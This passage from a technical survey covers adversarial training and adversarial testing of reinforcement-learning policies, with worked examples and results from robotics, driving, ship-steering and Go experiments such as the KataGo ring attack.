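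The switch of Peng and colleagues partly answers the objection, because it blocks any action the teacher would be unlikely to take and doesn't have to detect the danger. But it checks each action separately. With a handful of possible actions and a probability threshold of 0.1, it would allow ten actions in a row that the teacher takes with probability 0.1 each, although the teacher would produce that sequence only once in ten billion attempts. A switch that checked whole sequences could block it, but would also block many harmless improvements. The lane-changing learner of Huang and colleagues ended up 3 m/s faster than its teacher, presumably by combining moves in ways the teacher rarely would.

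## Simulation experiments that train against an adversary

A teacher can protect a learner only from dangers the teacher recognises. An adversary instead learns which disturbances make the learner perform badly, so it can find failures that nobody anticipated. Its designers still have to decide what it may disturb and how strongly.

A learner fails more often during training when it trains against an adversary. The possible benefit is that the finished policy fails less often, and the experiments measure almost only how often that policy fails.

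### A game between learner and adversary

Suppose a robot can reach its charger by two routes, and an adversary can disturb it on either one. The returns are:

| Route | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −20 |
| Slow | 6 | 4 |

A learner that trains undisturbed settles on the fast route. If the adversary disturbs every run, the fast route returns −20 and the slow one 4, so the learner settles on the slow route, but only after taking the fast route and receiving −20 at least once. If a stronger adversary brings both routes down to −20, the learner learns nothing, because every choice has the same return.

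This is a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) writes the value of a state in such a game as

V\*(s) = max_π min_o Σ_a π(a | s) [R(s, a, o) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, o) V\*(s′)]

where o is the adversary's action, and both the reward R and the probabilities P of the next state depend on what the two players do. The learner looks for the policy with the highest return, given that the adversary will choose the most damaging reply. In the example the value is 4.

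Planning under uncertain dynamics leads to the same calculation. An engineer who doesn't know exactly how slippery a floor is can list the possibilities and plan for the worst of them. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard method, *robust value iteration*. It repeats the update

Q(s, a) ← min over P in B(s, a) of Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)]

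where Q(s, a) is the estimated return of action a in state s, and B(s, a) is the set of ways in which the world might respond. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 passes bring it below 1 percent of its starting value. The method harms nothing, since it is pure computation, but somebody has to supply the sets and the states have to fit in a table. Its adversary exists only in the calculation, like the one that Cohen and Hutter see in their pessimistic learner. Adversarial training replaces the exact minimum with a second network that finds harmful disturbances by trial and error. It can then handle a robot with many joints, but it loses the guarantee that the calculation will reach the right answer.

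### Training the two in turn

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, made training against an adversary practical for neural networks. They wanted policies that would still work when moved from a simulator to a real robot, so they treated every error in the simulator as an extra force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts like a force at the robot's feet against the direction of motion. A learner that can withstand any force within some limit should then cope with many modelling errors that nobody has identified.

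Their algorithm trains the two players alternately:

1. Give both players random policies.
2. Hold the adversary's policy fixed. Run the task with both players acting at every step, and update the learner to raise its total reward.
3. Hold the learner's policy fixed. Run the task again and update the adversary, whose reward is the learner's reward with the sign reversed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policies settle.

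The adversary has to keep learning, because a learner trained against a fixed adversary could adapt to that adversary's particular behavior. The adversary doesn't need to have the same actions available as the learner. Pinto and colleagues let it push on parts of the robot that the learner can't control directly, such as the feet.

They tested five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The scores below are for the best policy of each kind, without any disturbance:

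| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) | Torso and feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Three-link swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| One-legged hopper | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Two-legged walker | Feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

Pinto and colleagues claim that their method beats ordinary training even when no adversary is present. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starts, and the averages support the claim better than the best policies do. The adversarially trained group had the higher mean in every task except the easy pole task. Its best policies did better in two of the five tasks, by 7 and 8 percent, and slightly worse in two others.

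The adversarially trained policies also did better than ordinary ones when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the floor, which the adversary had never altered directly. The ordinary policies' scores fell considerably when the friction differed from training. These results all describe performance in deployment, and Pinto and colleagues report rewards throughout without counting how often the robots fell over during training.

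When the pole was upright and the cart was moving fast, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel. The cart then had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling, and could run out of track. Pushing the other way would have helped the learner, because the cart could have steadied the pole by slowing down.

### Making the adversary look for crashes

An adversary trained to lower the learner's reward does not necessarily cause accidents. Suppose a simulated car loses 0.3 points for each step on which it drives too slowly and 20 points for a collision. Over a run of 100 steps, the adversary gains 30 points by slowing the car on every step, but 20 by crashing it at the end. It therefore learns to cause traffic jams, and the car never practises avoiding a collision.

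Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, directed the adversary towards crashes by giving both players an opinion about risk. Each player has ten networks that estimate the return of every action. Where the networks disagree, the program treats the action as risky. The learner picks actions by the adjusted estimate

Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ Var[Q(s, a)]

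where Var is the variance of the estimates across the networks and λ is 0.1. If one action has an estimate of 5 with a variance of 40, its adjusted value is 1. An action with an estimate of 4 and a variance of 1 has an adjusted value of 3.9, so the learner prefers it. The adversary works with its own estimates and adds the variance term, so it heads for situations whose outcome is uncertain. Disagreement between networks is only a rough stand-in for danger, though. It is also high wherever the networks have little data, and ten networks can agree on an estimate that is wrong.

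The task was to drive around a simulated speedway. A collision or getting stuck incurred a 2.5-point penalty, far more than the reward for a step of good driving. The learner drove alone for the first 550,000 steps. After that, the adversary took full control of the car for one step after every ten steps by the learner. A single bad action seldom causes a crash, and random actions rarely combine to cause one, so the adversary has to plan a series of actions.

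The table gives the average catastrophe score per run, taking each method at its best. A score of 0 would mean no catastrophes.

| How the learner trained | No disturbance | Random disturbance | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, undisturbed | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ten networks, undisturbed | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Random disturbances | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random disturbances and variance penalty | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
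| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adversary and variance terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Each catastrophic step subtracts 2.5 points, so a score of −4.0 means 1.6 catastrophic steps per run, and −0.1 means one catastrophic step in 25 runs. The variance penalty made almost no difference against a trained adversary when the learner had practised only on random disturbances (−2.1 against −2.0). Combined with adversarial training, it made a tenfold difference. But both players use the variance in the last row, so the experiment can't separate the effects of a cautious learner and a more dangerous adversary.

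Pan and colleagues counted crashes in test runs, not in training. Before the adversary was introduced, the share of random actions in training fell from 100 to 2 percent over roughly half a million steps. A real car would be unlikely to survive this phase, so it would probably never reach the adversarial training.

A more direct remedy is to reward the adversary only for collisions, as Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) did in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*. This makes the contest a *general-sum game*, in which one player's gain is not always exactly the other's loss. Their adversary falsifies the car's observations of its own speed and heading and of the positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles. It first chooses a target acceleration for the car, and a second program then computes a small change to the observations that pushes the car's policy towards that target. Because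 the adversary learns by reinforcement, it can set up a collision over many steps, whereas several earlier adversaries looked only for the change that did the most immediate harm.

The car's policy has two constraints as well as its reward. When the observations are clean, its actions must have a low value for the adversary, meaning they are unlikely to lead to a collision. Its actions on falsified observations must also stay close to those on clean ones, which makes it less likely to lose its ability to drive in normal conditions. Fan and colleagues report a success rate at least 27.9 percent higher than that of the best earlier methods. That figure describes the policy after training. Training itself depends on collisions, because they are the adversary's only source of reward.

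### False observations and a safety limit

Safety requirements are usually stated as constraints on cost, but a learner trained to meet them can be vulnerable to small changes in what it observes. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied learners that maximise reward while keeping their expected cost below a limit. The adversary alters only the learner's observations, each by at most a small amount ε, which could represent a sensor error or a deliberate attack.

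In an ordinary task, an attacker tries to lower the reward. Liu and colleagues found that this is a poor way to make a learner break a safety limit, because a learner that makes no progress often stays away from danger. They compared two other attackers, one that maximises the cost and one that maximises the reward.

An attacker may want the learner to score well, because a policy can earn more reward by breaking a safety limit. For example, a simulated car might earn reward for speed but have a speed limit. If an attacker makes the car read its speed as slightly lower than it is, the car accelerates, earns more reward, and breaks the limit. More generally, the best safe policy has the highest reward of all the policies that respect the limit, so any policy with a higher reward must violate it. Such an attack is also hard to notice, since the learner seems to be doing unusually well.

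The best safe policy has no margin either. Suppose a robot on the ledge is allowed to fall in at most 1 percent of runs, and its policy falls in only half a percent. If a riskier policy is faster, the robot can earn more reward by using that policy in some runs, until its overall fall rate reaches 1 percent. Liu and colleagues prove that when policies can be mixed this way, the best safe policy is exactly at the limit whenever a more rewarding unsafe policy exists. A small disturbance can then push it over the limit.

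They also bound the harm from one false observation. If the policy's action probabilities change by at most L per unit of change in the observation, the expected future cost rises by at most

2Lε (p C + γC/(1 − γ))

where C is the highest cost of a single step and p is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state next. With L = 1, ε = 0.05, C = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 9.9 if no unsafe state is within reach and 10 if one is certain to follow. Liu and colleagues conclude from the term p that a policy should keep its distance from danger. That is sensible advice, but at such a discount factor the bound hardly depends on it, and a smoother policy would help far more.

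During robust training, the attacker falsified the observations while the learner gathered data, and the learner had to meet its cost limit under attack. ε increased gradually, because a strong attacker at the start can keep the learner from exploring. The tasks were running between two boundaries under a speed limit and running in a circle inside a safe zone, each with a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant". In the table, the attacker maximises reward, and the robust learner trained against the same kind of attacker.

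| Task | Ordinary learner: reward undisturbed | Ordinary learner: cost under attack | Robust learner: reward undisturbed | Robust learner: cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 561 | 184 | 498 | 0.04 |
| Drone, running | 346 | 79 | 226 | 6.6 |
| Ant, running | 703 | 121 | 596 | 1.6 |
| Car, circling | 447 | 89 | 275 | 1.7 |
| Drone, circling | 707 | 20 | 358 | 2.4 |
| Ant, circling | 187 | 81 | 123 | 3.0 |

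Without an attack, the ordinary learners had costs between 0 and 4.6, so they would have seemed nearly safe in a normal test. The attack raised the reward in four of the six tasks. In the circling tasks with the car and the drone, it lowered the reward sharply, from 707 to 122 for the drone, so it would have been easy to notice in those tasks.

Simpler defences did much worse. In the car's running task, training with random noise left the cost under attack at 184, no better than training without it. A standard method from ordinary reinforcement learning, which penalises the policy for acting differently on false and true observations, reduced the cost to 12. But in the drone's running task that method still had a cost of 43, which shows that a method designed to defend the reward can protect the constraint poorly.

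These drawbacks all appear in policies after training. Liu and colleagues note that the training itself could be expensive in the real world because it requires attacking the learner while it collects data. For a physical machine, this would mean provoking violations on purpose.

### Unstable learning

Pinto and colleagues acknowledged that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the learner from doing the task. Pan and colleagues likewise found that the learner couldn't earn any reward when they introduced their adversary at the start of training. The players are supposed to approach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own policy, but two neural networks that train in turn aren't guaranteed to reach one.

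A small calculation shows that this can fail even where a good equilibrium exists. Suppose a robot has drifted a distance x from its path. At each step the learner corrects a fraction k of the error and the adversary adds a fraction l, so the error becomes (1 − k + l)x. The learner's penalty is x² for the error plus (kx)² for the effort of correcting it. The adversary's reward is the learner's penalty minus 3(lx)² for its own effort. This is called a *linear-quadratic* problem because the error changes linearly and the penalties are quadratic.

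While the adversary does nothing, the learner's best k is about 0.62. Then the adversary takes its turn. By choosing l = 0.62, it cancels the correction exactly, so the error never shrinks. At every step it collects

(1 + 0.38 − 1.15)x² ≈ 0.24x²

and since this goes on forever, the total has no upper limit. Against a learner with k = 0.8, the same tactic would lose the adversary 0.28x² per step, and it would do better with a gentler push. The equilibrium lies at about k = 0.82 and l = 0.27. The learner would be safe there, but if it starts from the policy that is best without disturbances, its cost runs away before it arrives.

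Two changes prevent this. The learner can start from a policy that is already firm enough, or the designer can make force more expensive for the adversary. At a price of 4(lx)² instead of 3(lx)², cancelling the correction would lose the adversary about 0.15x² per step, even against the learner with k = 0.62. Most of the proposed remedies for unstable training restrain the adversary in some such way:

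- *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) uses a restrained adversary that makes the environment harder as training goes on. It reports better results than both robust and ordinary baselines on two tasks.
- *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) rewards both players for keeping some randomness in their policies, which makes the equilibrium easier to search for.
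- *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* lets the adversary's influence grow while the learner is doing well and shrink when training becomes unstable.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, avoid setting a price by having the adversary maximise a ratio:

J = (expected total cost to the learner) / (expected total of squared forces)

with later steps discounted in both totals. Doubling the force on every step quadruples the denominator. If this raises the learner's cost from 10 to 30, the ratio falls from 10 to 7.5 and the adversary is better off with the smaller force. If the cost rises to 50, the ratio goes up to 12.5 and the larger force pays. The adversary therefore pushes hard only where the damage grows faster than the square of the force. For the learner nothing changes except the size of its updates, since it simply tries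 to lower its own cost.

The idea resembles *H-infinity control*, a branch of engineering that limits the worst possible ratio of error to disturbance. Lee and Lee say that their method gives no such guarantee, because it uses the ratio for one particular adversary, not the worst ratio over all disturbances.

They tested the method on a cart that balances either one pole or two poles joined end to end, with 20 random seeds for each method. In the double-pole task, a fall ends the run with a penalty. Under a constant sideways force of 4 units, the new method's policies fell in 8 percent of runs, while those of the other main methods, including the algorithm of Pinto and colleagues, fell in 54 to 100 percent. The new method's average cost was 2.63, against 5.13 for the next best. With no force, its cost was about a thirteenth of the lowest cost among the other main methods.

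To test whether the adversary has to learn, Lee and Lee also trained a learner under random pushes. This was the strongest alternative under most conditions in the double-pole task, but at a force of 2 it had a cost of 2.54, compared with 0.62 for the ratio method.

With a single pole, the ratio method lost its advantage. Its cost without any force was 1.91, compared with 0.59 for the algorithm of Pinto and colleagues and 0.61 for training without disturbances. Both also did better than the ratio method under the largest force. A cart can easily recover one pole, and a fall doesn't end the run in this task, so an unrestrained adversary does little damage to learning and restraining it helps little. Lee and Lee counted falls only when they evaluated the finished policies, so it remains unknown whether restraining the adversary also reduces falls during training.

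### Overcautious policies

In the two-route example, a learner trained against an adversary takes the slow route, which earns 4 points less than the fast one in every undisturbed run. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often disturbances occur outside training. If their probability is q, the fast route earns 10 − 30q on average and the slow one 6 − 2q, so the fast route is better when q is below 1/7. With one disturbance per hundred runs, the fast route averages 9.70 and the slow one 5.98. The adversary disturbs the learner whenever doing so increases the adversary's reward, so the learner can't estimate from training how rare disturbances are elsewhere. The slow route may still be right if −20 stands for a wrecked robot, but the policy is overcautious if it stands for a late delivery.

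The robust learners of Liu and colleagues gave up between 11 and 49 percent of their undisturbed reward in the six tasks above. In the worst cases a learner stops doing the task. When Liu and colleagues combined the older penalty method with their own attackers, the circling ant earned a reward of 0.65, compared with 187 for the ordinary learner. Its cost was zero under every attack they list, so it would look like the safest policy if judged by cost alone.

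Schott and colleagues trace much of the problem to adversaries that are equally strong everywhere. A robot can recover from a strong disturbance on open ground, but the same disturbance makes a narrow bridge impossible to cross. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, the robot learns never to set out. In a small grid world with deadly squares, robust value iteration with a large set of possible disturbances produced a policy that avoided the path to the goal.

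Their remedy limits the damage and not the force. An attack is *reward-preserving* at level α if, in every state, a learner that adapts to the attack as well as possible can still reach a return of at least

Q_worst + α(Q_normal − Q_worst)

where Q_normal is the best return without any attack and Q_worst the best return under the strongest one. In the grid world, a version with α = 0.3 found its way to the goal while still allowing for disturbances.

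In the two-route example, suppose the adversary pushes each route down exactly to this level. With α = 0.5, the fast route returns −20 + 0.5 × 30 = −5 and the slow route returns 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, so the learner still chooses the slow route. With α = 0.9, the returns are 7 and 5.8, so the learner chooses the fast route. The choice switches at α = 6/7. The value of α therefore sets how much weight a rare disaster gets relative to everyday performance.

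The rule also makes learning possible against an adversary that could ruin both routes. If the worst return is −20 for both, then at α = 0.5 the fast route returns −5 and the slow one −7. The learner can tell the routes apart again, but now it prefers the fast one. Schott and colleagues prove more generally that if the strongest attack reduces every return to the same minimum, a reward-preserving attack leaves the normal order of choices intact. The learner can then practise recovering from disturbances, but it gets no reason to choose a safer route. To give it a reason, the designer has to limit the strongest attack so that some routes have higher returns under it than others.

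A neural network can't compute the best returns exactly, so the practical version estimates them:

1. A slowly updated copy of the learner's policy stands in for the best possible one.
2. Further networks estimate the return of that copy under attacks of different strengths.
3. In each state, the program tries 40 strengths and finds the largest that should still preserve the required return.
4. It draws the actual strength at random, so that 99 percent of draws fall below this value and a few very hard attacks still occur.

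Schott and colleagues tested this on the simulated two-legged runner, with an attacker that falsified its observations. They trained a learner normally for 20 million steps, then under attack for another 30 million. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. The learner trained at 0.6 had higher returns than learners trained under attacks of random strength, and it kept more of its performance when it wasn't attacked. The evidence is thin, with one robot, three random seeds per setting and no attacks on the physics. They reported returns but not the number of failures during or after training. The method still attacks the learner during training, though more mildly, and they haven't tested their suggestion that it could help with safe exploration.

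### Disturbances that the adversary never tried

Researchers use adversarial training in the hope that a learner that withstands the worst disturbances will withstand all others. Pinto and colleagues found some support for this, since training against adversarial forces helped their robots handle unfamiliar masses and friction, but later results are more mixed.

In the same experiments with the runner, Schott and colleagues found that learners trained under attacks of one fixed strength were robust at about that strength, but much less so against clearly weaker or stronger attacks. The drop against weaker attacks is surprising, because one would expect a learner that copes with a large disturbance to cope with a small one.

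Lee and Lee changed the masses of the two poles as well as the force. Their method had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations. In the ninth, with the lower pole at half its normal mass and the upper one at double, its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for a rival whose adversary replaced some of the learner's actions. Only the algorithm of Pinto and colleagues did worse there. When the sideways force rose to 6 units, above the adversary's training limit of 5, the share of runs that ended in a fall rose from 8 to 78 percent. That was still the lowest share among the main methods, but a method that fails so often would be useless as protection.

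Even within the permitted range of disturbances, a learner may not be robust if its adversary misses the most harmful ones. Liu and colleagues show that if a policy meets its cost limit under the attacker that causes the highest possible cost, it meets the limit under every other attacker with the same ε. This follows by definition, but the experiments only approximate that attacker. In the car's circling task, the learner trained against the cost attacker had a cost of 1.4 under that attacker and 9.0 under the one that maximises reward. A true worst-case attacker would have caused a cost at least as high as the reward attacker did, so the learner had trained against a weaker one and the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

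## Tests that search for the failures left after training

An adversary can miss the worst disturbances during training, so a finished policy may still fail in situations nobody has tried. The usual check is to run the policy many times under ordinary conditions and count the failures. This measures deployment safety and works well when failures are common.

### How many trials a rare failure takes

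If a policy fails with probability p per trial, the chance that n independent trials show no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car maker for whom one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The car is worth selling only if it has fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. If the true rate is at that limit, a test of 100 million miles has a 37 percent chance of showing no accident. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes 300 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 60 miles an hour would need nearly six years to cover that distance, and the test would have to start again after any change to the policy.

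Simulated miles cost less than real ones, but finding a rare failure takes just as many. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. After about 275,000 training runs, the median humanoid fell once in 110,000 runs. A tester would need about 330,000 random runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the training took.

The researchers also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in training. After 500,000 random test runs, 36 of the versions had never fallen, so these tests couldn't identify the most reliable one. The last version wasn't necessarily the best choice, because reliability went up and down during training.

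### Learning where to look

Earlier versions of a learner fail more often than the finished one, and they leave a record of where they failed. Uesato and colleagues use that record as follows:

1. During training, record each run's starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the learner was adding to its actions, and whether it failed. Leave out the earliest runs, when it failed very often.
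2. Train a neural network, the *failure predictor* f, to estimate the probability of failure from the starting condition and the version of the learner.
3. To find a failure, draw many ordinary starting conditions (1,000 race tracks, or 10,000 standing poses for the humanoid). Run the finished policy only on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. Repeat with a new draw until the policy fails.
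4. To estimate the failure rate, draw ordinary starting conditions one at a time and keep each with probability √f. Run the policy on those, then weight the results to undo the selection.

Scoring a starting condition costs almost nothing compared with running the policy. The table shows how many runs it took on average to find one failure, as the median and range over five learners per task:

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
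|---|---|---|
| Driving on a race track | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

For the humanoid, this cut the median search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. On a physical machine, each failure found would be a real accident, though the tester would need far fewer runs to find it.

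Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting conditions that had led to failures in training. For the humanoid, finding a failure this way took a median of about 10,000 runs, and for one of the five learners the method found none. That learner could handle every starting pose that had made it fall in training, but it still fell from others.

### Undoing the selection

A tester who picks dangerous starting conditions will see more failures than ordinary use would produce. Step 4 corrects for this with an *importance weight*, which is the probability of a starting condition in ordinary use divided by its probability in the test.

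Suppose the robot on the ledge starts on the outer row in 1 percent of ordinary runs and by the wall in the rest. It falls in 4 percent of the runs that start on the outer row and never in the others, so its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004. A thousand random runs would have a 67 percent chance of showing no fall at all. If the tester starts half of the thousand runs on the outer row, about 20 of them end in a fall. The raw rate of 2 percent is fifty times too high, but each fall has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the estimate becomes

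20 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0004

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions of the test, as long as every starting condition that can lead to failure has some chance of being selected. A single test can still be well off. Suppose the robot also falls in 1 in 10,000 of the runs that start by the wall, which raises the true rate to about 0.0005. The 500 wall runs have only a 5 percent chance of including such a fall, and its weight would be 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. About 19 tests in 20 would therefore give an estimate near 0.0004, slightly below the true rate, and the remaining one would give about 0.0024.

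The square root in step 4 limits this problem by keeping some tests on conditions that look safe. If the predictor rates one pose 400 times as dangerous as another, the program is only 20 times as likely to keep it. Uesato and colleagues prove that this choice gives the estimate the lowest possible variance when the predictor is accurate. To come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95 percent of the time, their method needed 750 runs in driving, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, their method needed 15,000 runs and random testing needed 510,000. When they used the method to choose among the 50 versions, the version it picked was more than three times as reliable as the one picked by random testing.

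### When strong and weak versions fail differently

All of this assumes that weak and strong versions of the learner fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a failure probability that splits into two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ)

where g(x) is the difficulty of starting condition x and h(θ) is the weakness of version θ. The early versions supply plenty of failures from which to learn g. The network may badly misjudge h for the finished version, but this does no harm, because multiplying every prediction by the same number doesn't change which starting condition looks most dangerous. It doesn't change the weighted estimate either.

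If the finished learner falls from poses that its predecessors always handled, the predictor directs the tests to the wrong poses. The search may then take longer than random testing, and the estimated failure rate will often be too low, as in the example with the wall. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests and relying on their results if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help with failures too rare for random tests to find, which are the reason for using a predictor.

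The method also depends on a learner that failed often during training. If a teacher blocked every catastrophe, the method would have few failures to learn from, although a record of the blocked attempts might work instead.

### Returning failures to training

Once engineers know where a policy fails, they can train it further on those situations. Uesato and colleagues did a simple version of this by hand, training their driving learners on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test. This reduced the failure rate about twentyfold.

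*Falsification* is an automated search for starting conditions and events that make the learner break a safety rule, which engineers state in formal logic. In *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020) used the rule that a car must never hit the vehicle ahead or drive backwards. Their program scores each simulated run by how far the car stayed from breaking the rule. Closer misses score lower, so the program can search towards a collision even before any run has produced one. Uesato and colleagues couldn't search this way, because their only signal was whether the learner had failed.

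The car first trained for 200,000 steps without an adversary. The program then ran after every ten rounds of training. It tried different starting positions, speeds and accelerations for the vehicle ahead, kept those with the lowest scores, and sampled new ones similar to them. The car then trained on ten of the resulting scenarios. The vehicle ahead always started at a safe distance, so that a good driver could avoid a collision.

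Wang, Nair and Althoff trained ten policies with each method and tested them on 28,037 scenarios based on recorded German motorway traffic. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision:

| Training | Braking assistant | Adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 4.59% | 0.24% |
| Adversary network, as in Pinto and colleagues | 2.70% | 0.17% |
| Falsification | 0.015% | 0 |

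They attribute the falsification program's advantage over the adversary network to the fact that the network searches for low reward, not specifically for danger. This can't explain the braking results, because the braking assistant lost reward only for colliding or reversing. A more likely reason is that the network received a signal only when the car failed, while the falsification program could also learn from near misses.

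The table reports zero collisions, but a policy with none in 28,037 runs could still have a collision rate as high as about 1 in 9,000, at 95 percent confidence. Wang, Nair and Althoff also left falsified scenarios out of the final test, so the results measure how the policies perform in ordinary traffic, not under a new search for failures.

Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, did include falsified scenarios in their tests. Their learner steers a ship that must give way when it crosses another ship's path, meets one head-on or overtakes one. A ship that never meets another obeys these rules trivially, so the program first brings the two ships into an encounter and then looks for a violation. The other ship must also obey the rules, so that any violation is the learner's fault.

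The researchers compared training on random scenarios with training on falsified ones, using three search methods for the latter. Each test had 10,000 scenarios:

| Result | Trained on random scenarios | Trained on falsified scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Random test: obeyed the rules in an encounter | 78% | 89 to 90% |
| Random test: reached the destination | 75% | 44 to 47% |
| Falsified test: obeyed the rules in an encounter | 36% | 72 to 73% |

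Training on falsified scenarios halved the rate of violations in ordinary encounters, but the ships then reached their destination less than half the time. This resembles the overcaution that adversaries can produce by disturbing a learner throughout training. The ships also still broke the rules in more than a quarter of the encounters in the falsified test, whose scenarios came from the same kind of search as the training scenarios.

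### Repeated attack and defence in Go

If each round of attack and training removes some failures, enough rounds might remove them all. The board game Go is a favourable place to test this. The best programs are far stronger than any human, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Because Go is already adversarial, a program also shouldn't have to give up playing strength to become robust.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself and chooses moves using a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. The adversary trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it could query that copy's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary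 took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo.

The adversary won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays much better than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, and KataGo often predicts that it will win until one move before the capture. People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before.

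An attack on the final KataGo network also worked well on a network from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. An attack that beat the much earlier network didn't transfer to the later ones. For Go at least, the assumption that weak and strong versions fail in related ways seems to hold only if the weak version isn't too weak.

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary lost all 50 games against a newer KataGo network at only 32 visits. After further training against the new networks, the adversary won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

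Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put three defences to the same test. One was the developer's own, after much more training. For another, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The last was a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type was the cause. They then looked for adversaries that could beat each defended program:

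| Defence | Visits per move by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, until December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions, until May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same, against the same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| The same, against the last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
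| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, KataGo beat every adversary it had trained against in nearly every game. The adversary that won 81 percent was new to it and had taken less than 5 percent as much computing to train. Repeated adversarial training therefore stopped each known attack and made new ones harder, especially when KataGo searched more, but it didn't remove the weakness. Every adversary in the table except the one that won 91 percent still captured rings, with variations that make little difference to a human defender.

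Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work. But in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to withstand them. They also suggest methods that train a program against a population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of two such methods, League and PSRO, in another two-player game. The methods mostly produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent. But every finished policy eventually lost more than half its games to a new opponent trained against it.

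### Finding a failure and ruling failures out

One repeatable failure proves that a policy can fail, but it reveals a flaw only if a better policy could have avoided it. This is why the falsification programs limit how other cars and ships can behave. In a coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an adversary without such limits collected no coins, and every policy it played with scored zero. Adversaries that had to play rationally found real weaknesses. One policy relied on the players passing each other clockwise, and the adversary exploited this to bring both players to a standstill.

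A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because a different attack may still work. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. After they added a rule against such passes, that adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the rule in place, and it learned the ring attack and won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search.

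Robots that have trained against an adversary can have the same problem. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) built four versions of an attack in which the adversary gets an extra reward for exploring. One simulated walker had learned to keep its body low, and an older attack on its observations couldn't make it fall, but the new attack made it lean forward until it fell. Across four tasks, such attacks reduced the performance of learners trained with a leading defence by 34 to 54 percent. A defence that withstood one version of the attack could still fail against another.

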